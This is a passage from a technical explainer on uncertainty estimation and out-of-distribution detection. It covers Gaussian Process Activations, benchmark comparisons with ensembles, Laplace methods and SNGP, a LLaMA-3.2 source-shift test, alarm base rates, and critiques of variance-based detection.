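5. Carry the variances to the output with the rule for weighted sums and with tangents for later activation functions.

The mean stays the same because a Gaussian process corrects its prior mean only where observations differ from it. Here each observation equals the prior mean. If $Z$ is the set of stored points and $z_*$ the new pre-activation,

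$$\mu(z_*)=\phi(z_*)+\mathbf k_*^\top K^{-1}\big(\underbrace{\phi(Z)}_{\text{observed}}-\underbrace{\phi(Z)}_{\text{prior mean}}\big)=\phi(z_*).$$

Suppose a layer has one ReLU unit with a stored pre-activation of 2, and a new input gives a pre-activation of 3. A Gaussian process with a prior mean of 0 would predict 0.61 × 2 = 1.21, which would change the network's output. With ReLU as the prior mean, the prediction is 3 + 0.61 × (2 − 2) = 3, as in the original network. The variance is 0.63 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the observed value.

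Using tangents, as in Streamlining, also leaves the means in later layers unchanged, so the mean logits are exactly those of the original network. The variance affects the class probabilities only at the end, through the extended MacKay formula, and the reported accuracies match those of the original networks.

The variance calculated from only the nearest points is never smaller than the variance calculated from all the stored points. In the earlier example, the variance halfway between two observations is 0.35, but it would be 0.63 if the calculation included only one of them. A second GAPA layer adds its own variance to the variance it receives. If the incoming variance is 0.5, the slope of the activation function is 1 and the layer's own variance is 0.63, the total is 1.13.

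The length scale is the median distance between training points, and each unit's maximum standard deviation is the standard deviation of its pre-activations over the training set.

The variance is better understood as a measure of distance from the training data, in units that the rest of the network can process, than as epistemic uncertainty, which is what Bergna and colleagues call it. The value of ReLU at 3, for example, is known exactly. The variance doesn't depend on the labels, so it would be the same if half the training labels were wrong. And if the frozen network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as training inputs (feature collapse), the variance will be the same for both.

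The upper limit also keeps GAPA from removing the overconfidence of ReLU networks extremely far from the data. Suppose the mean logit at distance $\delta$ is $3\delta$ and its variance can't exceed 9. MacKay's formula then gives a probability of at least 0.80 at $\delta=1$ and more than 0.999999 at $\delta=10$. SNGP's mean logits, by contrast, can't grow without limit because its cosine functions are bounded.

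### Detection and calibration results

Bergna and colleagues first tested GAPA on a small network trained on MNIST digits, with pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) as the unfamiliar images. The AUROCs below are calculated from the entropy of the predictions.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | NLL | Test time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.919 | 0.005 | 0.068 | 1.2 |
| Ensemble | 0.936 | 0.038 | 0.069 | 11.9 |
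| GAPA | 0.963 | 0.016 | 0.073 | 2.1 |
| Laplace, Kronecker-factored | 0.971 | 0.042 | 0.102 | 2.9 |

GAPA detected clothing better than the ensemble did and took about a sixth of the time, but the Laplace approximation detected it better still. Calibration on the digits got worse, and the ECE rose from 0.005 to 0.016. The original network was already well calibrated, and GAPA adds some variance even for new digits because they rarely coincide with stored points. This probably makes the network slightly underconfident. A table in the paper's appendix lists an AUROC of 0.960 and an ECE of 0.049 for GAPA on what appears to be the same test, so it is uncertain how much calibration worsened.

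In the opposite direction, from clothing to digits, GAPA had an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.863 for the ensemble and 0.909 for the Laplace approximation.

The next test used networks trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the unfamiliar data. VaLLA is a variational version of the linearized Laplace approximation.

| Method | AUROC, ResNet-44 | AUROC, ResNet-56 | NLL, ResNet-56 | Test time, ResNet-56 (s) |
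|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.885 | 0.924 | 0.252 | 0.9 |
| SNGP | 0.901 | 0.940 | 0.229 | 3.0 |
| GAPA | 0.931 | 0.953 | 0.230 | 3.3 |
| VaLLA | 0.928 | 0.960 | 0.188 | 364 |

GAPA was about as good at detection as VaLLA and a hundred times faster, but VaLLA's probabilities for familiar images were clearly better. On the smaller ResNet-20, VaLLA was also clearly better at detection, 0.940 to 0.907. The comparison leaves out the most obvious baseline, the plain distance to the nearest stored pre-activation. It also leaves out ensembles and DDU, which did best on the same pair of datasets in tests by Mukhoti and colleagues. Those tests used a larger network, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

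GAPA had the lowest NLL on all three large regression datasets. On taxi data, for example, its NLL was 3.112, compared with 3.232 for VaLLA and 3.631 for an ensemble. For regression, however, GAPA also trains a small network to predict the noise for each input, which may account for part of the gain.

### Layers, memory and covariance

Detection and calibration favor different layers. Bergna and colleagues varied the placement in a four-layer network:

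| GAPA layer | NLL, digits | AUROC, digits | NLL, clothing | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.072 | 0.915 | 0.326 | 0.870 |
| Third | 0.068 | 0.933 | 0.309 | 0.901 |
| Fourth | 0.117 | 0.951 | 0.353 | 0.973 |
| All four | 0.142 | 0.953 | 0.384 | 0.974 |

Using the last layer worked best for detection, and using the third gave the best probabilities. Using all four layers hardly improved detection and gave the worst NLL. A team that needs both good detection and good probabilities could take its class probabilities from the original network and use the GAPA variance only to flag inputs, much as DDU keeps its two scores separate.

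Memory is the method's main limitation. On digits, the AUROC rose from 0.897 with 10 stored points to 0.933 with 10,000 and 0.953 with 40,000, and then leveled off. With too few points, even familiar images were far from all of them, and the NLL rose to 0.248. K-means clustering reached the plateau with fewer points than a method that picks widely spaced examples. In a language model with 3,072 activations per token, 100,000 stored points take up about 1.2 gigabytes per layer at four bytes per number.

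The number of neighbors matters mostly for calibration. Increasing it from one to 500 lowered the ECE on digits from about 0.062 to 0.015, while the AUROC rose only from 0.950 to 0.963. Each prediction also took about eight times as long.

GAPA also treats units as independent. In the first GAPA layer they are independent by definition, but in later layers this means dropping their covariances. The paper's "Full" version, which presumably keeps them, raised the AUROC from 0.963 to 0.969 on digits and from 0.941 to 0.990 on clothing, but took more than four times as long. In the language model, a full covariance matrix would have 9.4 million entries per token.

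### The test on a language model

Bergna and colleagues also added GAPA to LLaMA-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. They collected about 12 million pre-activations from WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and compressed them. The task was to distinguish new WikiText passages from passages of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For each passage, they sampled the logits from their propagated means and variances, used the samples to compute the mutual information of each next-token prediction, and averaged the results.

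With more than about 1,000 stored points, this score separated the two sources better than the entropy of the original predictions did, even at the single temperature that gave the best result on the test data. A last-layer Laplace approximation did no better than chance, apparently because its curvature estimate was close to zero. Later layers generally worked better than earlier ones, though performance dropped in the middle of the network.

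However, developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, and the paper acknowledges that OpenWebText is most likely not out-of-distribution for LLaMA. It was new only relative to the stored WikiText pre-activations. The test therefore shows that GAPA can detect a change of source, but not that it can detect text the model handles badly. Detecting such text would require stored points that represent all of the model's training data, which developers rarely publish in full.

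This limitation can be useful for a narrower purpose. A company that has tested a general model only on insurance letters could store pre-activations from those letters and flag anything else, regardless of what the model was originally trained on.

### When to prefer it to a weight posterior

GAPA suits a team that has a trained network and representative inputs, can't retrain, and must keep the existing outputs. If the team only needs to flag out-of-distribution inputs and doesn't need a variance at the output, a feature density or the distance to the nearest stored point is simpler and worth trying first.

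A weight posterior is better when the uncertainty should reflect what the network has learned from the labels. Two plausible sets of weights can disagree about an input close to the training data, and GAPA can't represent that disagreement. Weight posteriors also seem better for improving probabilities on familiar data, given VaLLA's lower NLL.

Ensembles remain hard to beat when there is enough compute for several networks. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Ensembles were among the methods that clearly outperformed a single network at detecting images of textures, plants and animals from other datasets. The single network was highly competitive at abstaining on likely errors, so the case for more elaborate methods is stronger for detection than for abstention.

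## Whether high uncertainty reveals an unfamiliar input

Most of the detection results so far are AUROCs, which compare one familiar input with one unfamiliar input at a time. In a working system, however, most inputs are familiar, and someone has to choose the score above which to raise an alarm. Researchers also dispute whether high uncertainty is a sign of unfamiliarity.

### From a score to an alarm

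Building a detector takes four steps:

1. Choose a score, such as mutual information or the distance to the nearest training features.
2. Compute it for familiar inputs that the network did not train on. Scores on the training data itself are usually too low, because the network has fitted those examples.
3. Set the threshold so that an acceptable share of these inputs exceeds it. With 1,000 inputs and a limit of 5%, it is the score that exactly 50 of them exceed.
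4. Test the detector on unfamiliar inputs that played no part in choosing the score. Some should resemble the training data (near OOD) and some should look very different (far OOD).

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses the OpenOOD benchmark, which specifies the test sets for the last step. For a CIFAR-10 network, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain similar photographs but of different classes. The far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

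*AOE* (2026) lists OpenOOD results for a common baseline that measures uncertainty as one minus the maximum probability. For CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.88 on the near sets and 0.91 on the far sets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector still missed 48% of the near images and 32% of the far ones.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of them and falsely flags 10% of the familiar ones. Among 10,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar, and 90 of those raise an alarm. So do 990 of the 9,900 familiar inputs. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are right, or about 8%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is unfamiliar, and the detector catches a share $t$ of those and falsely flags a share $f$ of the rest,

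$$P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar. If the detector could still catch 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%, 48% of its alarms would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 90% would be correct. Real detectors, however, catch fewer unfamiliar inputs as the threshold gets stricter. The CIFAR-10 baseline catches 52% of near out-of-distribution images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so if 1% of inputs were such images, about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

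Unlike AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs in the test set. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as particularly informative when such inputs are rare. But it is useful only if the test set has a realistic share of them, and few teams know what that share is.

### The case for variance

*An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (Ancell, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) gives the basic argument for using variance. Training on more data of some kind reduces epistemic uncertainty about inputs of that kind, so it should be high for inputs of a kind missing from the training data.

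They tested this on small synthetic images showing either a bright spot on a noisy background or only the noise. A Bayesian network estimated the spot's brightness. For images without a spot, aleatoric uncertainty was high because a very faint spot looks like noise. Epistemic uncertainty was low because half of the training images had no spot. They then created unfamiliar images by adding unusual noise or overlaying pictures from another dataset, and flagged images whose epistemic uncertainty was high compared with its values on validation data. This worked about as well as a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real images from generated ones.

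The argument depends on the assumption that plausible weight settings give similar predictions for familiar inputs and different predictions for unfamiliar ones. Ancell and colleagues chose simple images and obvious corruption, which favor this assumption.

### Uncertain about the familiar, certain about the unfamiliar

Experiments in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Yucen Li and colleagues, show that networks can be uncertain about familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other familiar ones. Scores computed from the logits distinguished only these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

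The networks were also certain about many unfamiliar images. On pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, logit-based scores did no better than chance. Across 14 ImageNet models and several datasets of unfamiliar images, these scores missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones.

Feature-based scores can separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, but they fail if the network never learned the features that distinguish the new class. Yucen Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average relative to their usual spread, detected the dogs with an AUROC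 of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

To find out how much the features themselves limit detection, the researchers trained a linear classifier on labeled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector has no such labels, but even with them the classifier couldn't separate the two groups completely. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier, or one that also used earlier layers, might do better.

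Keeping only the feature directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

There is little evidence from language models. Yucen Li and colleagues tested BART, an older model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, a random score would miss 95% of unfamiliar ones. Uncertainty scores missed more than 95% of pairs from one unfamiliar dataset (SNLI) and more than 92% from another (QNLI).

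The SNLI result may be harmless, because SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, and the model may answer many of its pairs correctly. The QNLI result is better evidence of a dangerous failure, because the task there is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The test of Gaussian Process Activations on LLaMA-3.2 was more successful, but it showed only that the method could detect a change of source.

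### Why the usual remedies fall short

Larger models trained on more data detect unfamiliar inputs better, but Yucen Li and colleagues found that on ImageNet-OOD the models' features improved extremely slowly with scale. Even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, their linear classifier had an AUROC below 95%, and practical detectors did considerably worse.

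They object that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as familiar data accumulates, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In the earlier Laplace example, a weight had a variance of 0.1 after 100 training examples. If an unfamiliar input multiplies that weight by 5, its logit has a variance of 25 × 0.1 = 2.5. With 10,000 examples, the weight's variance falls to 1/901 and the logit's to 0.028. The researchers saw this effect with a last-layer Laplace approximation on three classes, where detection got worse as the training set grew and approached that of an ordinary network.

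This argument holds only if the data determines all the weights that matter, as it does for a small last layer on fixed features. But the weights attached to MNIST's black border pixels keep their prior variance however many digits the network is trained on. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel also keeps its variance wherever there is no data. So whether epistemic uncertainty vanishes depends on the model.

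Outlier exposure trains the network to give every class equal probability on a collection of unfamiliar images. In a test with CIFAR-10, it improved detection of new classes on most datasets, but not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which the network should still recognize.

Another approach is to add an extra class for "anything else". The researchers trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more similar to keyboards and porcupines.

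Another approach models the density of the inputs, $p(x)$, and flags inputs where it is low. But the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$, and familiar data only gives the denominator. Suppose familiar inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones are Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect density model flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Flagging only large positive values raises the AUROC to 0.921. A detector can therefore improve by describing the familiar data less accurately, but this requires knowing which side the unfamiliar inputs lie on.

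### What the prior implies where there is no data

Even exact Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee high uncertainty away from the data. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, give the example of a model that allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data has ruled out one of them, no uncertainty remains, even at inputs far from the data.

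Neural networks can represent many more functions, but the same principle applies. The architecture and the prior over the weights together make some functions more plausible than others before any data is observed. This prior over functions determines how much the observations narrow down the function's values at other inputs.

A Bayesian network with a suitable prior becomes a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity, so we can study exactly in that limit whether high uncertainty reveals an unfamiliar input. The network's activation function determines the kernel. With an RBF kernel, the posterior variance behaves roughly like an inverted density of the data, so it is high where data are sparse. This doesn't hold with ReLU, because the prior variance isn't constant and the covariance between two points isn't a function of their distance.

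For example, if a network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, whatever the weights are. A noise-free observation at $x=1$ therefore also fixes the output at $x=10$, where the variance is zero. An RBF kernel with a length scale of 1 would give the full prior variance there. Biases weaken this effect, but the variance still doesn't measure distance.

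In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) computed exact posteriors for infinitely wide networks on points in two clusters. The uncertainty followed the shape of the data when the network used cosine activations, but not when it used ReLU. Finite-width networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved the same way, so a poor approximation of the posterior didn't cause the ReLU result.

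They also trained an infinitely wide ReLU model on images of two digits. It was more certain about one picture of clothing than about one new image of one of those digits. They picked the most extreme image from each group, so the comparison shows that the scores overlap but not by how much.

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good generalization can conflict with out-of-distribution detection. On data with a repeating pattern, a prior that favors periodic functions gave a mean squared test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for an RBF prior. But with the periodic prior, uncertainty stayed low outside the range of the training data. If the pattern continues there, the low uncertainty is correct because the predictions are good, but it doesn't reveal that the inputs are unfamiliar.

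Low uncertainty is dangerous when the model's assumptions are wrong. In *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression*, Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues (2021) used data with two possible outcomes for each input and a Bayesian network that could predict only a single Gaussian of fixed width. The network predicted the average of the two outcomes with low uncertainty. A car that steered this way would drive between the two lanes at a fork in the road. Cervera and colleagues add that training calibrates uncertainty only where there is data, and that the uncertainty values elsewhere are arbitrary.

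### Gaps between clusters of data

Approximating the posterior can also remove uncertainty that the exact posterior would have. This matters for variance propagation because most of the weight distributions it uses, including those from IVON, are independent Gaussians.

Suppose a network computes $f(x)=b+w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the training data shows that $f$ is 0 at $x=1$ and $x=-1$. Then $w_1$ and $w_2$ must equal $-b$, but $b$ can still vary. If $b$ has a variance of 1, the variance of $f$ is 0 at both data points and 1 at $x=0$. If $b$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent, each with a variance of 1, the variance of $f$ is 2 at the data points and 1 at $x=0$. Shrinking these independent variances enough to fit the data also removes the uncertainty at $x=0$.

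Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved this limitation for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and independent Gaussian weights. Take two points $p$ and $q$ on a line through the origin, with the origin between them, and a point $r$ on the same line that is closer to the origin than either. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)]\le\mathrm{Var}[f(p)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

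If the variance is 0.01 at both clusters, it can't exceed 0.02 at $r$. For Monte Carlo dropout on the hidden units, the variance anywhere on the line segment between two points never exceeds the larger of the variances at its ends.

Networks with two or more hidden layers can represent any continuous pattern of variances, even with independent weights, but in tests, training didn't find good ones. Variational inference and dropout often understated the standard deviation between the clusters by a factor of ten, and adding layers didn't help. When training started from a solution with high uncertainty between the clusters, that uncertainty disappeared, so the training objective is at least partly responsible.

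Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, are more optimistic about deep networks. In their example, a network with three hidden layers gave clearly higher uncertainty between the clusters than a network with one hidden layer, but lower uncertainty than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) offers a practical test for such gaps, which is to sort a dataset by one of its inputs, train on the outer two thirds and test on the middle third. On two UCI datasets, about energy efficiency and ship propulsion, both variational inference and an ordinary network made severely overconfident predictions. The linearized Laplace approximation, with a full covariance matrix for the weights, avoided this. However, the networks had only 50 units per layer, and a full covariance matrix is impractical for large networks.

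### Replies to the critique

One reply is to use only epistemic uncertainty, which should be low for a familiar but ambiguous photograph. Yucen Li and colleagues based most of their evidence about uncertainty on scores from a single set of logits, which can't separate epistemic uncertainty from ambiguity. Hofman and colleagues tested an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and found that mutual information, a measure of epistemic uncertainty, detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.860. Toure and Stephens trained a Bayesian network on pictures of clothing and showed it Japanese characters. The AUROC was 0.665 for maximum probability and 0.724 for mutual information. They caution that such scores aren't universally reliable detectors.

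How well a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on how it is trained. Toure and Stephens randomly replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels, which makes the data more ambiguous without changing the images. With their main type of Bayesian network, trained end to end, mutual information changed by less than 0.05% for each 1% rise in aleatoric uncertainty. With two other types, one using Monte Carlo dropout, the change averaged about 0.1% on pictures of clothing. When they added a Bayesian final part of the main type to a frozen network, the change was 0.7% to 1.8%. Methods that add uncertainty estimates to an already trained network may therefore confuse ambiguity with unfamiliarity.

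Last-layer methods also can't flag the dogs that have the same features as cats, however well they separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

Another option is to choose a prior under which variance grows with distance from the training data, as SNGP and DUE do. This addresses the objection about priors but not the one about features, because feature collapse can still give a dog and a cat nearly the same features. A distance score can also flag harmless changes, such as a new camera whose pictures the network classifies correctly.

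The most modest reply is to use uncertainty to catch likely errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. A warning about a photograph with several objects is then useful if the network is likely to choose the wrong one, and an unfamiliar input that the network handles well needs no warning. This fits Hofman and colleagues' finding that total uncertainty gives the best ranking for abstention. However, this approach misses errors made with low uncertainty, such as when the network confidently calls a dog a cat.

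Catching errors can also be hard. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Every detector without labeled examples of unfamiliar materials had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance over 264 settings. Using the detectors' scores to decide when to abstain closed at most 37% of the gap between random and perfect abstention.

### Detectors that use no variance

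The detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) sample weights near the trained ones and measure how much the network's output changes, so they rely on the same kind of disagreement as mutual information. The table compares their AUROCs on OpenOOD with those of two simpler detectors that use a single network. One measures the distance to the nearest training features, and the other uses the maximum class probability.

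| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled weights, online version | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Sampled weights, offline version | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest training features | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Maximum probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |

Sampling the weights gave the best results on the far out-of-distribution sets. On the near sets, which are harder, both versions did worse than using the maximum probability of an ordinary network.

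On ImageNet, the strongest detectors in *Don't Replace, Complement* (November 2026) also work without weight variance. With a vision transformer, the best existing detectors were versions of the Mahalanobis distance, with AUROCs of 0.801 on near sets and 0.933 on far sets. With ResNet-50, the best was ASH, which removes small activations before computing the score, at 0.782 on near sets and 0.957 on far sets. The paper's own method adds a second signal to a Mahalanobis detector. With the transformer, it reached 0.811 on the near sets but lost about 0.01 on the far sets. With ResNet-50, it beat ASH on the near sets by only 0.0006.

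Such small differences mean little. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) repeats standard tests and reports scores on the far out-of-distribution sets up to 0.013 lower than the published ones, apparently because the sets contained slightly different images. The paper also attributes an inflated gain in detection to cues that reveal which dataset an image came from.

Models that connect images with text can use knowledge about classes outside the training set. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses one such model, CLIP, to compare each image with descriptions of things outside the familiar classes. With ImageNet as the familiar data, this method reached an AUROC of 0.967 on textures and 0.842 on NINCO, one of the near sets. This partly answers the critique by Yucen Li and colleagues, because the detector no longer depends on features that a classifier learned only to separate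 the familiar classes. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the detector still missed 61% of the NINCO images.

### Reading a score and responding to an alarm

The detectors measure different things, and each has its own blind spot:

| Score | What a high value indicates | Unfamiliar inputs it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, or one minus the maximum probability | No single known label clearly fits | New classes that resemble one known class |
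| Mutual information or output variance | Plausible weight settings disagree | Inputs on which all plausible settings agree |
| Distance to training features | The features are unlike those of the stored inputs | Inputs whose differences the network ignores |
| Low input density | The input is rare according to a model of the familiar data | Inputs in regions where familiar data is common |
| Probability of an "anything else" class | The input resembles the outliers used in training | New kinds of outliers |

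Total uncertainty is the best starting point for a team mainly concerned about wrong answers. If new classes are the main danger, a distance score is a better start, and mutual information is worth adding if the team already has an ensemble. A team can use two scores with separate thresholds, but their false alarms add up, so if each score flags a different 5% of familiar inputs, together they flag 10%.

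When the system raises an alarm, it should withhold its automatic answer and pass the input to a person or a safe fallback. More than nine in ten alarms may be false, so this response has to cause little disruption. Asking for a second photograph might be fine, but stopping a production line for every alarm would be a mistake.

The person who reviews the input can then find out why it was flagged. If it is ambiguous, a clearer picture or another measurement may show which class it belongs to. If it shows a familiar class under new conditions, such as an image from a new hospital scanner, the team should label a sample of such inputs and measure the network's accuracy on them before deciding whether to retrain it. If it belongs to a new class, none of the network's labels can be right, so the team should collect examples and add the class.

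The number of alarms can be more informative than any single alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, 1,000 familiar inputs produce about 100 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. If 1% of the inputs are unfamiliar and the detector catches 90% of them, the expected number rises to 108, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation. If 10% are unfamiliar, the expected number is 180, which is enough to justify looking for a common cause, such as a faulty sensor or a new type of customer.
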